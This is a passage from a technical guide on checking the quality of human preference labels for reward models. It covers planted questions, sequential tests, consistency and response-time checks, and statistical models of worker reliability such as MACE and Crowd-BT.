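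It is slow to find that many settled answers by hand. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, suggest using an existing reward model to pick the pairs it is most certain about. They tested one reward model on six preference datasets. In most of the datasets, among the tenth of pairs it was most certain about, the model matched the recorded preference more than 90% of the time. Experts should still check the selection, as the team also suggests. A reward model that has learned to favour long responses could be certain about a pair just because one response is longer.

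### When workers recognise the test

Planted questions work only if workers treat them like any other question. If the set is small, its questions soon repeat, and workers who notice can tell one another which ones are planted. *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*, by Checco, Bates and Demartini, shows that cooperating workers can use the set's limited size to identify the planted questions. *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* (2021) notes that workers could then answer only those questions carefully, which would make the check useless. The survey adds that planted questions can train workers if they come with feedback. Immediate feedback reveals which questions were planted, so a developer should not reuse them for testing.

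Workers can also find the answer without judging anything. In *Ensuring Reliable Participation in Subjective Video Quality Tests Across Platforms*, Naderi and Cutler (2025) retested 26 people with suspicious records from a task comparing the quality of paired videos. Fifteen of them passed the usual planted questions but failed once file details no longer revealed the answers. In a later study on Amazon Mechanical Turk, redesigned planted questions screened out 38.8% of submissions. In the remaining submissions, participants passed a second, hidden set of planted questions 97.5% of the time.

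The old planted questions let bad work through and also made the scores less accurate. The study included lightly compressed videos that should have looked the same as the originals, so they should have scored near 0 on a scale from −3 to 3. They scored −1.6 with no planted questions, −1.9 with the old ones and −0.1 with the redesigned ones. The old questions probably favoured people who judged by the file details, because those people passed while some who watched the videos made mistakes. Text comparisons have different giveaways, such as a planted pair that is much shorter than the rest or has an unusually bad reply. Developers can check for them by asking a colleague to pick out the planted questions from a mixed batch.

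Liu, Cai and colleagues tested whether disguising attention checks matters when collecting preference labels. They recruited 90 people on Prolific, who each judged which of two replies was safer in nine comparisons, two of which were planted as checks. Half the participants saw ordinary-looking planted pairs with clear answers, and the other half saw the same pairs with an added sentence identifying the attention check and the reply to select. Everyone received £1, plus £0.50 for getting both checks right.

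With the disguised questions, people who passed got 92.2% of the other seven comparisons right and people who failed got 81.1%. With the openly marked questions, the figures were 90.3% and 83.3%. The gap was therefore 11 points with the disguised questions and 7 with the openly marked ones, but with only 45 people in each half of the experiment, that four-point difference could easily be chance.

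The comparison was also flawed because, on one marked question, the added sentence told people to select a reply that explained how to hurt a former partner on social media. Anyone who followed the main instruction and chose the safer reply would have failed.

The most useful result may be that the groups who failed the planted questions still got more than 80% of the other comparisons right, when random clickers would have got about 50%. Most of them must have been reading, and had probably made a mistake on a planted question. Two planted questions are also too few to screen out random clickers, who pass both a quarter of the time.

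### Stopping the test early

A developer can decide when to stop testing a worker as the answers come in. Many workers' early answers show whether they are clicking at random, so the developer can save the remaining comparisons for doubtful cases. *Optimal Stopping and Worker Selection in Crowdsourcing* (2017) traces this approach, called sequential testing, to the statistician Abraham Wald's work in 1945.

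In the 65% example, each worker starts with a score of 1. The developer multiplies it by 1.3 (0.65 / 0.5) for every match with the expert and by 0.7 (0.35 / 0.5) for every mismatch. The score is how many times more likely the worker's record is for a careful worker than for a clicker. The developer clears the worker if the score reaches 19 and flags them if it falls to 1/19. These limits keep both error rates at about 5%, since 0.95 / 0.05 is 19. Twelve matches in a row are enough to clear a worker. On average, the test takes about 60 comparisons for either kind of worker, about half the 115 a fixed test needs.

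Klie and colleagues recommend a related method from manufacturing for checking batches of labels. The developer sets an acceptable error rate and an unacceptable one, then has an expert inspect a small sample. The batch passes if the sample has very few errors and fails if it has many. The expert inspects a second sample only if the result falls in between. Klie and colleagues found that such methods can cut the number of labels inspected by up to 50% compared with estimating the error rate directly, with the same statistical guarantees. However, the developer learns only whether to accept the batch and doesn't get a precise error rate.

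Sequential tests need rules designed for repeated checking. Applying an ordinary 5% cutoff after every new label raises the total false-alarm rate well above 5%, because each check gives a careful worker another chance to fail through bad luck. *Chatbot Arena* checked each user at only five points in their first 100 votes and used a cutoff five times stricter for each check. It chose the points at random so that users could not time their behaviour around them.

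The team tested the method on 25 users who had typed repetitive or meaningless prompts and 25 normal users. At the stricter of two settings, it flagged 13 of the abnormal users and one normal user. The users it missed tended to behave abnormally only some of the time. Thirteen of the 14 flags were correct, but half of the users in this trial were abnormal. If only 5% were abnormal, the same detection rates would make about four in ten flags correct.

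### Workers who adjust their effort to the test

All the calculations so far assume that workers behave the same way whatever test they face. People who know that a bonus or their job depends on a pass mark may work just hard enough to reach it. Liu, Cai and colleagues analyse this with a principal-agent model from economics, in which one party pays another whose effort it cannot see. The company announces a base payment and a bonus for passing a test of n questions. The worker decides how hard to work by weighing the chance of the bonus against the effort.

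If the worker's effort were fixed above the pass mark, a longer test would quickly reduce the chance of failing through bad luck. A 10% chance of failing on 50 questions would drop to roughly 0.5% on 200. But a worker who knows the test is long can safely reduce their effort towards the pass mark, because luck matters less. The team proves that the chance of failing then falls only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of questions, so going from 50 questions to 200 cuts it by a little more than half.

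The pass mark therefore matters more to a developer than the length of the test. When the test is very long, workers make just enough effort to score slightly above the pass mark, so if the mark is low, people who could do better will work carelessly. The model also assumes that workers make the same effort on planted questions as on the rest. If they can recognise the planted ones, they can earn the bonus by answering only those carefully and clicking through everything else.

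Paying in proportion to the share of planted questions answered correctly avoids the sharp pass mark. In the model, the company's loss from being unable to see effort then shrinks in proportion to 1/n, faster than with a single bonus. Liu, Wang and colleagues prove that no other payment scheme can improve on that rate. The disadvantage, according to Liu, Cai and colleagues, is that proportional pay gives the company less direct control over how much effort a worker chooses to make. These mathematical results assume that workers calculate their best response. The Prolific experiment compared two kinds of planted question but didn't vary the test's length or the form of the bonus, so it doesn't show how closely real workers follow the model.

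## Checks that need no expert answer

Checking workers against an expert's answers takes the expert's time and depends on the expert's taste. Developers can also look for patterns in workers' choices, such as a sudden change in which summaries they prefer or a habit of clicking on the left. These checks are easy enough to run on every batch, but most of them measure consistency, and a worker can be perfectly consistent without reading the summaries.

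### The reference-preference rate

Stiennon and colleagues worried about "labeler drift", a shift in their workers' criteria as new people joined and experienced ones did more of the task. So in most batches they included comparisons between a human-written reference summary and one from a baseline model trained only to imitate such summaries. The rate at which workers preferred one kind to the other stayed about the same, apart from chance variation.

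The reference-preference rate is the share of these comparisons in which workers choose the reference. The developer only needs to know whether the rate changes, so nobody has to decide which summary is better.

Suppose careful workers choose the reference 70% of the time and random clickers choose it 50% of the time. If clickers supply a share s of the labels, the expected rate is:

rate = 0.70(1 − s) + 0.50s

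If the rate falls to 66%, solving for s gives 0.20, so random clicking on a fifth of the labels would explain the drop. A small shift in taste toward the baseline's style, with everyone now choosing the reference 66% of the time, would explain it equally well.

Each worker's rate helps tell these explanations apart. If clickers caused the drop, some workers will have rates near 50% and the rest will still be near 70%. If everyone's taste shifted, the rates will cluster around 66%. With 100 of these comparisons per worker, the standard deviation of the workers' rates would be about 9 points in the first case and 5 in the second. With only 20 comparisons each, the standard deviations would be about 13 and 11 points, a difference that is hard to detect in a small workforce. The developer can also compare each worker's current rate with their earlier one. If new recruits caused the drop, the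 experienced workers' rates will not have changed.

A worker who chooses the reference only 30% of the time over many comparisons is probably not a random clicker. They may have unusual taste, or they may have misunderstood the question and be picking the worse summary. *On Spammer Detection in Crowdsourcing Pairwise Comparison Tasks* (Ak, Abid and colleagues, 2021) calls someone who makes this mistake an inverted voter. A rate of 50% is more ambiguous, since it could come from random clicking or from a careful worker who likes both kinds of summary equally.

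The developer needs enough comparisons to tell a real drop from chance. If the true rate stayed at 70%, a drop of 4 points or more between two batches of 500 comparisons would still occur about 8% of the time. With batches of 2,000, it would occur only about 0.3% of the time.

The check also loses power as the two sides get closer in quality. If careful workers choose the reference 52% of the time, replacing a fifth of the labels with random clicks lowers the rate only to 51.6%. Detecting that change as reliably as the drop from 70% to 66% would take more than 100 times as many comparisons. If careful workers choose the reference exactly half the time, random clicking won't change the rate.

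Reference-preference rates are comparable only if the baseline also stays the same, because a better baseline would lower the rate even if the workers judged as before. Stiennon and colleagues trained several baselines during their project. Their early data include 5,404 comparisons between references and summaries from the first baseline, and 12,779 between references and summaries from a larger second one.

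*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) applies similar reasoning to votes on the public site Chatbot Arena to study whether people's standards are rising. Visitors see the models' names only after voting, and many of the models are fixed versions that visitors judge over many months, so a change in these models' results can't come from the models or their reputations. It could still come from their opponents, because the site keeps adding and retiring models. Stiennon and colleagues' check avoids this problem by fixing both sides of the comparison.

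### A shortcut that most workers shared

A very lopsided preference rate can be informative even if it never changes. In OpenAI's *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, where workers liked copied sentences, they chose the best of four texts instead of the better of two. This gave the team more information each time a worker read a prompt and lowered chance agreement to 25%.

Five workers answered each query in a 5% sample. Two of the researchers later answered 200 of these queries as well, 100 on picking the happiest continuation of a story and 100 on picking the best summary of a Reddit post.

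| How often two people chose the same text | Story continuations | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 25% | 25% |
| Two workers | 38% (±2) | 46% (±2) |
| A worker and a researcher | 44% (±5) | 38% (±5) |
| Two researchers | 62% (±5) | 61% (±5) |

On the summaries, workers agreed with one another more often than with the researchers. The workers may have shared a standard that the researchers did not, but the 8-point gap is small enough that it could be due to chance.

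The workers' preferences were much clearer evidence. The team compared human-written summaries with a baseline that copied the first three sentences of the text. Three workers judged each of 1,024 comparisons per dataset. The majority preferred the copied sentences for 97% of Reddit posts and 89% of news articles. The trained model, which also copied heavily, beat the human summaries for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles.

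Random clicking can't explain these results, because it pulls the rate towards 50%. If the three workers voted independently, a 97% majority rate means each chose the copy about 90% of the time. Even if every other vote went to the copy, only about a fifth of the votes could be random clicks.

Ziegler and colleagues considered two explanations for workers' preference for copied text. The first was that they had told workers to penalise inaccuracy but hadn't mentioned copying, and copied sentences are usually accurate. They checked 30 Reddit summaries from each model and found 26 accurate ones from the model that copied heavily and 8 from a model trained to imitate human summaries. But accuracy alone doesn't explain why workers also preferred copies to summaries written by people. The researchers suspected that some workers mainly checked for copying, because this is much quicker than judging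 a summary properly.

Results from the later summarisation project partly support this. Simple copying did poorly with Stiennon and colleagues' workers on Reddit posts, which suggests that the 97% reflected how the earlier workers judged more than the quality of the copies. The comparison is not exact, because the projects also used different posts and summary lengths. On news articles, the later project's workers did prefer the first three sentences to the human summaries, and the researchers generally agreed with them when they checked. A lopsided rate is therefore a reason to read some of the comparisons before deciding that the workers are wrong.

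Ziegler and colleagues noticed the shortcut too late. They retrained the reward model while labels were still arriving, so some of a poor worker's labels might already have gone into training by the time the labelling company identified that worker. They recommended collecting labels in batches so there is time to check each batch before using it.

The same team had earlier asked workers for ratings from 1 to 10, which made checking harder. Workers adjusted their scores as the model's output changed, so the scores drifted during training. When most scores fell on a few values, such as 7 and 8, workers could also get past the filter with simple strategies.

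### Repeated pairs and swapped sides

Showing a worker the same pair twice, some time apart, tests whether they make the same choice again. A random clicker does so half the time. If a careful worker chooses response A with probability p each time, the chance of two matching choices is p² + (1 − p)². This is 79% when p is 88%, but only 52% when p is 60%, so close pairs are nearly useless for this test.

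The developer should swap the sides when repeating a pair. Otherwise, a fixed-answer spammer who always clicks left will make the same choice every time and look like the most reliable worker on the project. The table shows the expected results for four kinds of worker if the developer shuffles the sides. The careful worker chooses the better response 88% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 2 in the Bradley-Terry model.

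| Check | Careful worker | Random clicker | Always picks the left | Always picks the longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the left response | 50% | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Same choice when the pair returns unchanged | 79% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Same choice when the pair returns with sides swapped | 79% | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| Contradictory choices among three responses | 3% | 25% | 25% | 0% |

The worker who always picks the longer response does at least as well as the careful worker on every check. Detecting shortcuts based on the text, including a preference for copied sentences, requires a different test, such as pairs in which the longer response is clearly worse.

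About 27 repeated pairs are enough to tell the random clicker from the careful worker in the table, misclassifying each around 5% of the time. This requires 27 extra labels and no expert time. Workers may remember a pair and repeat their first choice without rereading it, so the developer should leave a long gap between the two showings.

Counting a worker's left and right choices is a free check for position bias. A worker who chooses the left response 65 times out of 100 probably has this bias, since only 3 or 4 careful workers in 1,000 would get a count that far from 50 in either direction. The count does not detect random clickers or workers who alternate between left and right.

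Position counts also provide information that agreement with other workers does not. Ak and colleagues collected people's choices between pairs of images and added artificial spammers to the data. Some spammers voted at random, some always chose the same side, and some chose the opposite of a real person's choice. All three kinds scored about equally low on agreement with the other workers, so the scores could not distinguish one kind from another. The scores of spammers and real workers also overlapped heavily once spammers made up 30% of the pool on a matter of taste, or 40% on a task with clearer answers.

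Real people can be inconsistent. In PRISM, a dataset in which people rated model responses from 1 to 100, Ghafouri and colleagues found that one person rated the same exchange, in which the user said hello and the model offered to help, 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. That person probably had no real opinion of such a bland reply. Another person rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and then 54. A careful reader might find that answer balanced one day and evasive another.

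The typical PRISM rater gave scores at least 15 points apart on 56% of the nearly identical pairs they rated, but across all such pairs the figure was only 20%. Both can be true only if the more consistent half of the raters supplied most of the pairs, so many of the high individual rates are probably based on very few pairs.

Wording also affects ratings. In a second dataset, people rated how harmful various requests were. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to an equivalent request in different words. Among pairs with equivalent meanings, 17% of the ratings differed by more than 30 points.

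Ghafouri and colleagues say that inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks, so a developer can't treat it as proof of carelessness. Consistency checks also miss workers who misunderstand the question in the same way every time.

### Contradictory choices

If a worker prefers A to B and B to C but prefers C to A, the choices form a cycle. Three comparisons can come out in eight ways, two of which are cycles, so a random clicker produces a cycle 25% of the time. The careful worker in the table produces one about 3% of the time when the reward gap is 2 between A and B and again between B and C. Telling the two workers apart takes about 25 sets of three comparisons, or 75 labels.

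With closer responses, the check is much weaker. If each gap is 1, careful workers produce cycles 13% of the time, and the check needs roughly 105 sets, or 315 labels. Some cycles are also reasonable. A worker might choose A over B for accuracy and B over C for clarity, then choose C over A because C has a much better tone.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022), in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, looked for a different contradiction. They asked people for the percentage chance that one system was better than another, and then for the chance that the second was better than the first. The two answers should add up to 100%. They allowed some error, but excluded anyone whose answers added up to more than 110% on even one pair of systems.

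In one trial of the coherence test, 60 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers each made four comparisons between sets of AI-generated images. One system received the original description, such as "ball on a chair", and the other received the same words in scrambled order. Removing workers who failed the test, were not native English speakers or had submitted more than once left 29.

Those 29 expressed a stronger preference for the images made from the original descriptions, as the team expected, but the average answers had favoured those images even before filtering. The excluded workers were more willing to say that the better system was probably better than to say that the worse one was probably not better. Many of them may have looked at the images carefully but been bad at probability.

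The test also passes some careless workers. A worker who picks both percentages at random has a 60% chance of staying under the limit on one comparison and about a 13% chance on all four. A worker who always answers 50% will pass every time. The rule sets no lower limit, so a worker who gives each system a 20% chance of being better also passes.

### Response times

A developer can estimate how long a pair of responses takes to read. At 240 words a minute, two 300-word responses take two and a half minutes in total. A worker who chooses after five seconds hasn't read both, but may still have a good reason for the choice. If one response begins by answering the wrong question, a careful worker can reject it without reading the rest.

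Response times are more useful when compared across many of a worker's pairs. Careful workers usually take longer when the responses are longer, whereas a random clicker's times depend little on length. This check misses people who leave the page open before clicking at random, and it can wrongly flag fast readers and people who know the subject well. Pressure to work quickly makes the problem worse, because workers who check for copying instead of reading are among the fastest.

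### Attention tests and written reasons

Zhang and colleagues combined several checks when they built Community Alignment, the preference dataset that accompanies the five-country study. They asked workers to follow their own opinions, so an expert's preferences could not serve as the standard. They removed more than 350 people for failing multiple checks on quality or performance. The finished dataset contains comparisons from 3,603 people.

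Each attention test offered four responses, only one of which related to the prompt. If the prompt asked for a school science essay, the other three might be a recipe, a joke and advice about booking a cruise. A random clicker will pass each test a quarter of the time.

Workers saw too few attention tests. Each worker completed ten training tasks, and 9.4% of the training tasks were attention tests, so the average worker saw less than one. Workers were removed after failing two, and many random clickers would not have seen that many. The 85% pass mark for each group was also fairly loose. A group would just meet it if a fifth of its members clicked at random and everyone else passed.

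Written explanations probably contributed more to quality control. During training, auditors rated a sample of the workers' explanations as high, medium or low quality. At least 85% of a group's explanations had to be rated medium or high before the group could start the main task. In the main task, workers explained 28% of their choices. The team removed people who repeatedly gave poor explanations, pasted the same text or appeared to be using AI to write their answers.

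If a worker chooses an unpopular response and explains that it respects their religious beliefs, they are clearly dissenting. A worker who writes "good answer" every time may not be reading. But people can invent a reason after choosing carelessly, and a chatbot can write a convincing one. Auditors may also give low ratings to reasons they disagree with.

Requiring workers to write can change who takes part. Zhang and colleagues required explanations in English, even from workers in Brazil, France, India and Italy, so the auditors could read them. They acknowledge that the dataset may not represent people in those countries who don't speak English, and that the requirement may have made it harder to recruit people with less education. Letting workers write in their own language would avoid this, but the developer would need auditors for every language.

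In Stiennon and colleagues' project, workers had to write what each summary seemed to mean, which also made it harder to click through without reading. Ziegler and colleagues suggested asking workers to describe a problem with a summary. This makes honest work easier to check on subjective tasks, because two people who disagree about which problem is the worst can usually still recognise that the other has found a real one.

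### Screening votes on public sites

Public comparison sites can't train their voters or ask them to explain every choice without driving many of them away. According to *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (Zhao, Rush and Goyal, 2024), Chatbot Arena used software to block bots, limited daily votes per IP address and removed duplicates of the most common prompts. It also compared each user's votes with earlier votes on the same pairs of models.

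*SciArena* (2025), a site for comparing AI answers to questions about scientific literature, uses the same test and sets out the calculation. For each new vote, the site computes:

p = (number of past votes at least as high as the new one + 1) / (number of past votes + 1)

Suppose a vote for model X counts as 1 and a vote for model Y as 0. If 29 of the 99 past votes were for X, a new vote for X has a p-value of (29 + 1)/(99 + 1), or 0.30. The site adds up −2 ln(p) over all of a user's votes, so this vote adds 2.4 to the total. It flags the user if the total exceeds a limit taken from the chi-squared distribution, whose mean rises by 2 with each vote.

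This method is poor at finding random clickers. In the example, a vote for Y has a p of 1 and adds nothing to the total, because every past vote was at least 0. When past votes are evenly split, a random clicker adds 1.4 with each vote for X and 0 with each vote for Y, or 0.7 on average, so their total falls further below the limit as they keep voting. The test is better at finding people who keep making unusual choices in the direction it measures. This weakness may help explain why it missed nearly half of the abnormal users in the *Chatbot Arena* trial.

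Zhao and colleagues tested how much random votes could distort Chatbot Arena's rankings. They took 55,000 votes, replaced some with random ones and tracked the ranks of three of the 64 models. With 10% random votes, one model rose from 39th place to 34th, another fell from 36th to 41st, and the third stayed at 21st. Together, the three models appeared in fewer than 10% of the comparisons, so their ranks were easier to change than those of models with more votes.

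Removing voters who disagree with others would not solve this. Zhao and colleagues asked four committed computer science students to judge answers to open-ended questions on five qualities, such as reasoning and writing style. The students had clear guidelines and unlimited time, but their agreement ranged from slightly below chance to a kappa of 0.27. On questions like these, a low agreement score is weak evidence that someone isn't trying.

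Zhao and colleagues suggest comparing how each user ranks the models overall, since people who disagree about single answers often agree about which model is better. A worker's reference-preference rate applies the same idea to only two sources of text. Both methods need many votes from the same person. Those votes are easier to link when voters must sign in, as on *3D Arena*, than when a site identifies them only by IP address, as Chatbot Arena did.

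## Estimating each worker's reliability from the labels alone

A developer usually knows neither the right answer to each comparison nor how reliable each worker is, but knowing either would make the other fairly easy to work out. The developer can therefore guess one, use the guess to estimate the other, and repeat until the estimates stop changing.

A small example shows why workers' reliability can be estimated without an answer key. Ana, Ben and Chloe label the same comparisons and make their mistakes independently. Ana is right 90% of the time, Ben 80% and Chloe 70%. The agreement formula for two independent people gives agreement rates of 74% for Ana and Ben, 66% for Ana and Chloe, and 62% for Ben and Chloe. The developer sees only these three rates, not how often each worker is right.

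A worker's edge here means 2 × accuracy − 1, which is 0 for a random clicker and 1 for someone who is always right. Doubling two workers' agreement rate and subtracting 1 gives the product of their edges. The products are 0.48 and 0.32 for the two pairs that include Ana, and 0.24 for the pair that doesn't. The square of Ana's edge is therefore 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24, or 0.64, so her edge is 0.8 and her accuracy is 90%.

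However, the square of −0.8 is also 0.64. The three would agree just as often if they were right only 10%, 20% and 30% of the time. The developer can't rule this out from the labels alone, and so has to assume that most workers are right more often than wrong. The calculation also works only if the workers' mistakes are independent. If Ben and Chloe share a bias, it will overestimate their accuracy and underestimate Ana's.

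### Models for questions with a right answer

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, estimated how often people make mistakes in filling in patient records, without knowing the true answers. They used expectation-maximisation (EM), which alternates between estimating the answers and estimating the error rates.

Suppose the developer currently estimates that one worker is right 90% of the time and two others are each right 60% of the time. The first worker chooses response A and the others choose B. The odds in favour of A are (0.9 / 0.1) × (0.4 / 0.6)², or 4 to 1, so A has an 80% probability of being the better response even though most workers chose B. The first worker then gets credit for 0.8 of a correct answer on this comparison, and the other two get 0.2 each. The developer averages each worker's credits over all their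 comparisons to get new accuracy estimates, then uses these to work out the answers again.

The full method estimates a separate error rate for each true answer. A worker who always clicks left has a 100% chance of choosing left whichever response is better, so their labels have no effect on the estimated answers.

Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2013) used a simpler model in *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE*. On each question, a worker either gives the correct answer or ignores the question and follows a personal habit, such as always choosing the first option or choosing at random. The program estimates each worker's habit and how often they give a real answer (their "trustworthiness"). The team accepts that people who try can still be wrong, but a model with more parameters can fit coincidences in the labels rather than real patterns.

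Hovy and colleagues tested MACE on three language tasks for which experts had supplied answers. The trustworthiness scores from its better version had a correlation of 0.90 or 0.91 with workers' true accuracy, compared with 0.73 to 0.81 for workers' average agreement with one another. The team also notes that removing the worker who disagrees most always raises the average agreement, whether or not that worker was right, so a developer can't tell from that average when to stop removing workers. MACE keeps every worker and gives their labels different weights.

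MACE can't distinguish a careless worker from a dissenting one, though. If the crowd's answers match the expert's, the careless worker and the dissenting worker who each agreed with the expert 70% of the time would both get a trustworthiness of about 0.4.

### Models for comparisons

Dawid and Skene's method and MACE treat each pair of responses as a separate question, so they need several workers to label the same pair. But the pairs are related. If response A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A would probably beat C, even if nobody has compared them. The Bradley-Terry model accounts for this by giving each response a reward, and two extensions add a reliability parameter for each worker.

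Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, introduced Crowd-BT. If σ is the logistic function, β is the worker's reliability and the gap is A's reward minus B's, then:

P(worker chooses A) = β × σ(gap) + (1 − β) × σ(−gap)

A worker with β = 1 follows the Bradley-Terry model, one with β = 1/2 chooses at random, and one with β = 0 reverses every preference. For β between 1/2 and 1, the model is the same as Cai and Li's attentiveness formula, with attentiveness equal to 2β − 1.

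The Boltzmann-rational model multiplies the reward gap by the reliability:

P(worker chooses A) = σ(β × gap)

Here β = 1 is an ideal worker, β = 0 is a random clicker, and β = −1 is someone who reverses every preference. *The Expertise Problem* (Daniels-Koch and Freedman, 2022) describes this as the typical way to model people in RLHF.

The two models make similar predictions about close pairs but different ones about obvious pairs. The table gives the chance of choosing the better response.

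| Reward gap | Ideal worker | Crowd-BT, β = 0.75 | Boltzmann-rational, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 62% | 62% |
| 2 | 88% | 69% | 73% |
| 4 | 98% | 74% | 88% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 75% | 95% |

Crowd-BT fits a worker who reads half the pairs and clicks randomly on the rest, because that worker gets a quarter of even the easiest pairs wrong. The Boltzmann-rational model fits a worker who reads everything but misses small differences. A developer can tell which model fits better by checking how often workers miss planted questions with very clear answers.

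### One algorithm step by step

*Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives a fast algorithm for fitting the Boltzmann-rational model. The algorithm doesn't need any questions with known answers, which Chen and colleagues needed to set the starting reliabilities for Crowd-BT.

The difficulty is that the model multiplies two unknowns, the reliability and the reward gap, inside a logistic curve. The team added a hidden variable for each comparison, drawn from what statisticians call a Pólya-Gamma distribution. This turns the curve into a quadratic, whose maximum has an exact formula. The only part of the hidden variable left in the calculation is a weight, w, for each comparison. The algorithm then runs as follows:

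1. Set every reward to 0 and every worker's reliability to 0.8.
2. For each comparison, take d, the reward of the chosen item minus the reward of the other one. Multiply it by the worker's reliability to get x, and set w = tanh(x/2) / (2x), or 1/4 if x is 0. The weight falls as x moves away from 0, to 0.19 when x is 2.
3. Update the rewards with the reliabilities held fixed, by solving a set of linear equations. Each label pushes the chosen item up and the other one down, in proportion to the worker's reliability. A label from a worker at 0 has no effect, and a label from a worker below 0 counts in favour of the item they rejected.
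4. Update each worker's reliability with the rewards held fixed: β = Σd / (2 × Σwd²), adding over that worker's comparisons.
5. Alternate steps 3 and 4 several times, shift the rewards so that they average 0, and rescale them to a standard spread. Return to step 2 until the fit stops improving.

The published pseudocode updates reliability first. However, when all rewards are 0, every d is also 0 and the reliability update has no information to use, so a run from these starting values has to update the rewards first.

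Suppose a worker has made four comparisons, and the current reward gaps between the items are 1, 1, 2 and 2. Each d is positive if the worker chose the item with the higher reward and negative otherwise. At the initial weight of 1/4, the denominator is 2 × 1/4 × (1 + 1 + 4 + 4), or 5.

| Worker's mistakes | Correct choices | Sum of d | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 of 4 | 6 | 1.2 |
| One small gap | 3 of 4 | 4 | 0.8 |
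| One large gap | 3 of 4 | 2 | 0.4 |
| Both small gaps | 2 of 4 | 2 | 0.4 |
| One small gap and one large gap | 2 of 4 | 0 | 0 |

An agreement rate would give the same score, 75%, to a worker who mislabeled a near-tie and one who missed an obvious difference. Here the first gets 0.8 and the second 0.4 after one update. If the rewards stayed the same, repeating steps 2 and 4 would raise the 0.8 to 0.94 and eventually to about 1, while the 0 would stay at 0.

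Four comparisons are very little evidence, so the team's program also pulls each reliability towards 0. With its default setting, the worker who missed one small gap gets 0.57 instead of 0.8. With 40 comparisons and the same pattern of mistakes, that worker would get 0.77.

### How well it worked

Shejole and colleagues tested the algorithm on two datasets with known answers. In the first, FaceAge, 4,091 workers made 250,249 comparisons between 9,150 photographs of faces, judging which person was older. In the second, 624 workers made 11,763 comparisons between 472 passages of text, judging which was harder to read. The table shows how many pairs of items each method put in the right order.

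| Method | What it estimates about workers | FaceAge | Reading passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| RankCentrality | Nothing | 78.04% | 65.22% |
| Bradley-Terry | Nothing | 79.01% | 68.04% |
| BARP | Bias for or against groups of items | 79.08% | 68.19% |
| FactorBT | Reliability and habits such as clicking left | 79.16% | 69.47% |
| Crowd-BT | Reliability | 79.17% | 70.02% |
| HTCV | Reliability, with a normal curve in place of the logistic one | 79.17% | 69.30% |
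| HBTL | Reliability, with the same Boltzmann-rational model | 79.20% | 69.53% |
| Shejole and colleagues' algorithm | Reliability | 79.21% | 69.59% |

Estimating reliability gained 0.2 percentage points over plain Bradley-Terry on the faces and up to 2 points on the passages, where Crowd-BT did best. The gain on the faces was probably small because FaceAge's creators had already removed workers who failed on pairs with large age differences. The new algorithm's clearest advantage over other methods that estimate reliability was speed. It took 7 seconds on FaceAge, compared with 83 for HBTL and 138 for Crowd-BT.

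The team then added simulated spammers, each making about as many comparisons as a real worker. Three tests used one kind of spammer each: those who chose at random, those who always favoured one side, and those who gave reversed answers. A fourth test mixed the three kinds equally. The team added between one and eight spammers for every ten real workers, so spammers made up 9% to 44% of the pool. On FaceAge, the new algorithm, HBTL and HTCV held up best, followed by Crowd-BT and FactorBT. Bradley-Terry, RankCentrality and BARP got much worse.

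Methods that count all labels equally suffer much more from workers who reverse their answers than from workers who choose at random. If 44% of workers choose at random, the crowd's lean towards the better item shrinks to 56% of its original size, but the better item still wins most comparisons. If 44% reverse their answers, the lean shrinks to about a ninth. Simulations that use reversed answers therefore overstate how much reliability estimates would help a developer whose main problem is random clicking.

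Shejole and colleagues' artificial datasets support this. When they drew reliabilities evenly from −1 to 1, the workers' preferences cancelled out on average, and methods that ignore reliability did badly even with 200 comparisons per worker. When they drew reliabilities from 0 to 1, so that nobody reversed their answers, the simpler methods did better than the new algorithm when comparisons were scarce. Estimating hundreds of reliabilities uses up information that could otherwise help estimate the rewards.

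The paper also proves that each round of updates gets close to the best available solution, but only under conditions far from those of real projects. The number of comparisons has to grow in proportion to workers × items, which is about 37 million for FaceAge, or 150 times the number in the dataset. The theorem also restricts rewards to between −0.1 and 0.1, so even an ideal worker would choose the better item at most 55% of the time. Evidence that the algorithm works in practice therefore has to come from the experiments.

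### Scale, sign and overlap

Doubling every reward gap and halving every reliability leaves the predicted choices unchanged, so an algorithm has to fix the scale by some convention, such as the standard spread of rewards in step 5. A reliability of 0.8 may therefore mean different things in different projects, and a worker can score above 1, as the worker who made no mistakes did.

Reversing every reward and every reliability also leaves the fit to the labels unchanged, just as Ana, Ben and Chloe could all have been mostly wrong. Starting every worker's reliability at 0.8 steers the algorithm towards the solution in which most workers are right.

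Workers' comparisons also have to overlap. Suppose one worker chooses A over B 88% of the time and nobody else has compared anything with A or B. The worker could be ideal with a reward gap of 2, or half as reliable with a gap of 4. Only other workers' choices can show which is true. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026) prove in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* that two conditions are enough to determine the rewards and reliabilities, except for scale, sign and the zero point of the rewards: a chain of comparisons connects all the items, and a chain of shared pairs with unequal rewards connects all the workers who aren't choosing at random.

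Precise estimates require many comparisons per worker as well as overlap. Even if the developer knew all the rewards, 50 comparisons at a reward gap of 1 would estimate an ideal worker's reliability with a standard error of about 0.3. The 95% range would be about 0.4 to 1.6 for an ideal worker and about −0.6 to 0.6 for a random clicker. With 200 comparisons each, the two ranges would be separate.

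### Why a consistent minority looks unreliable

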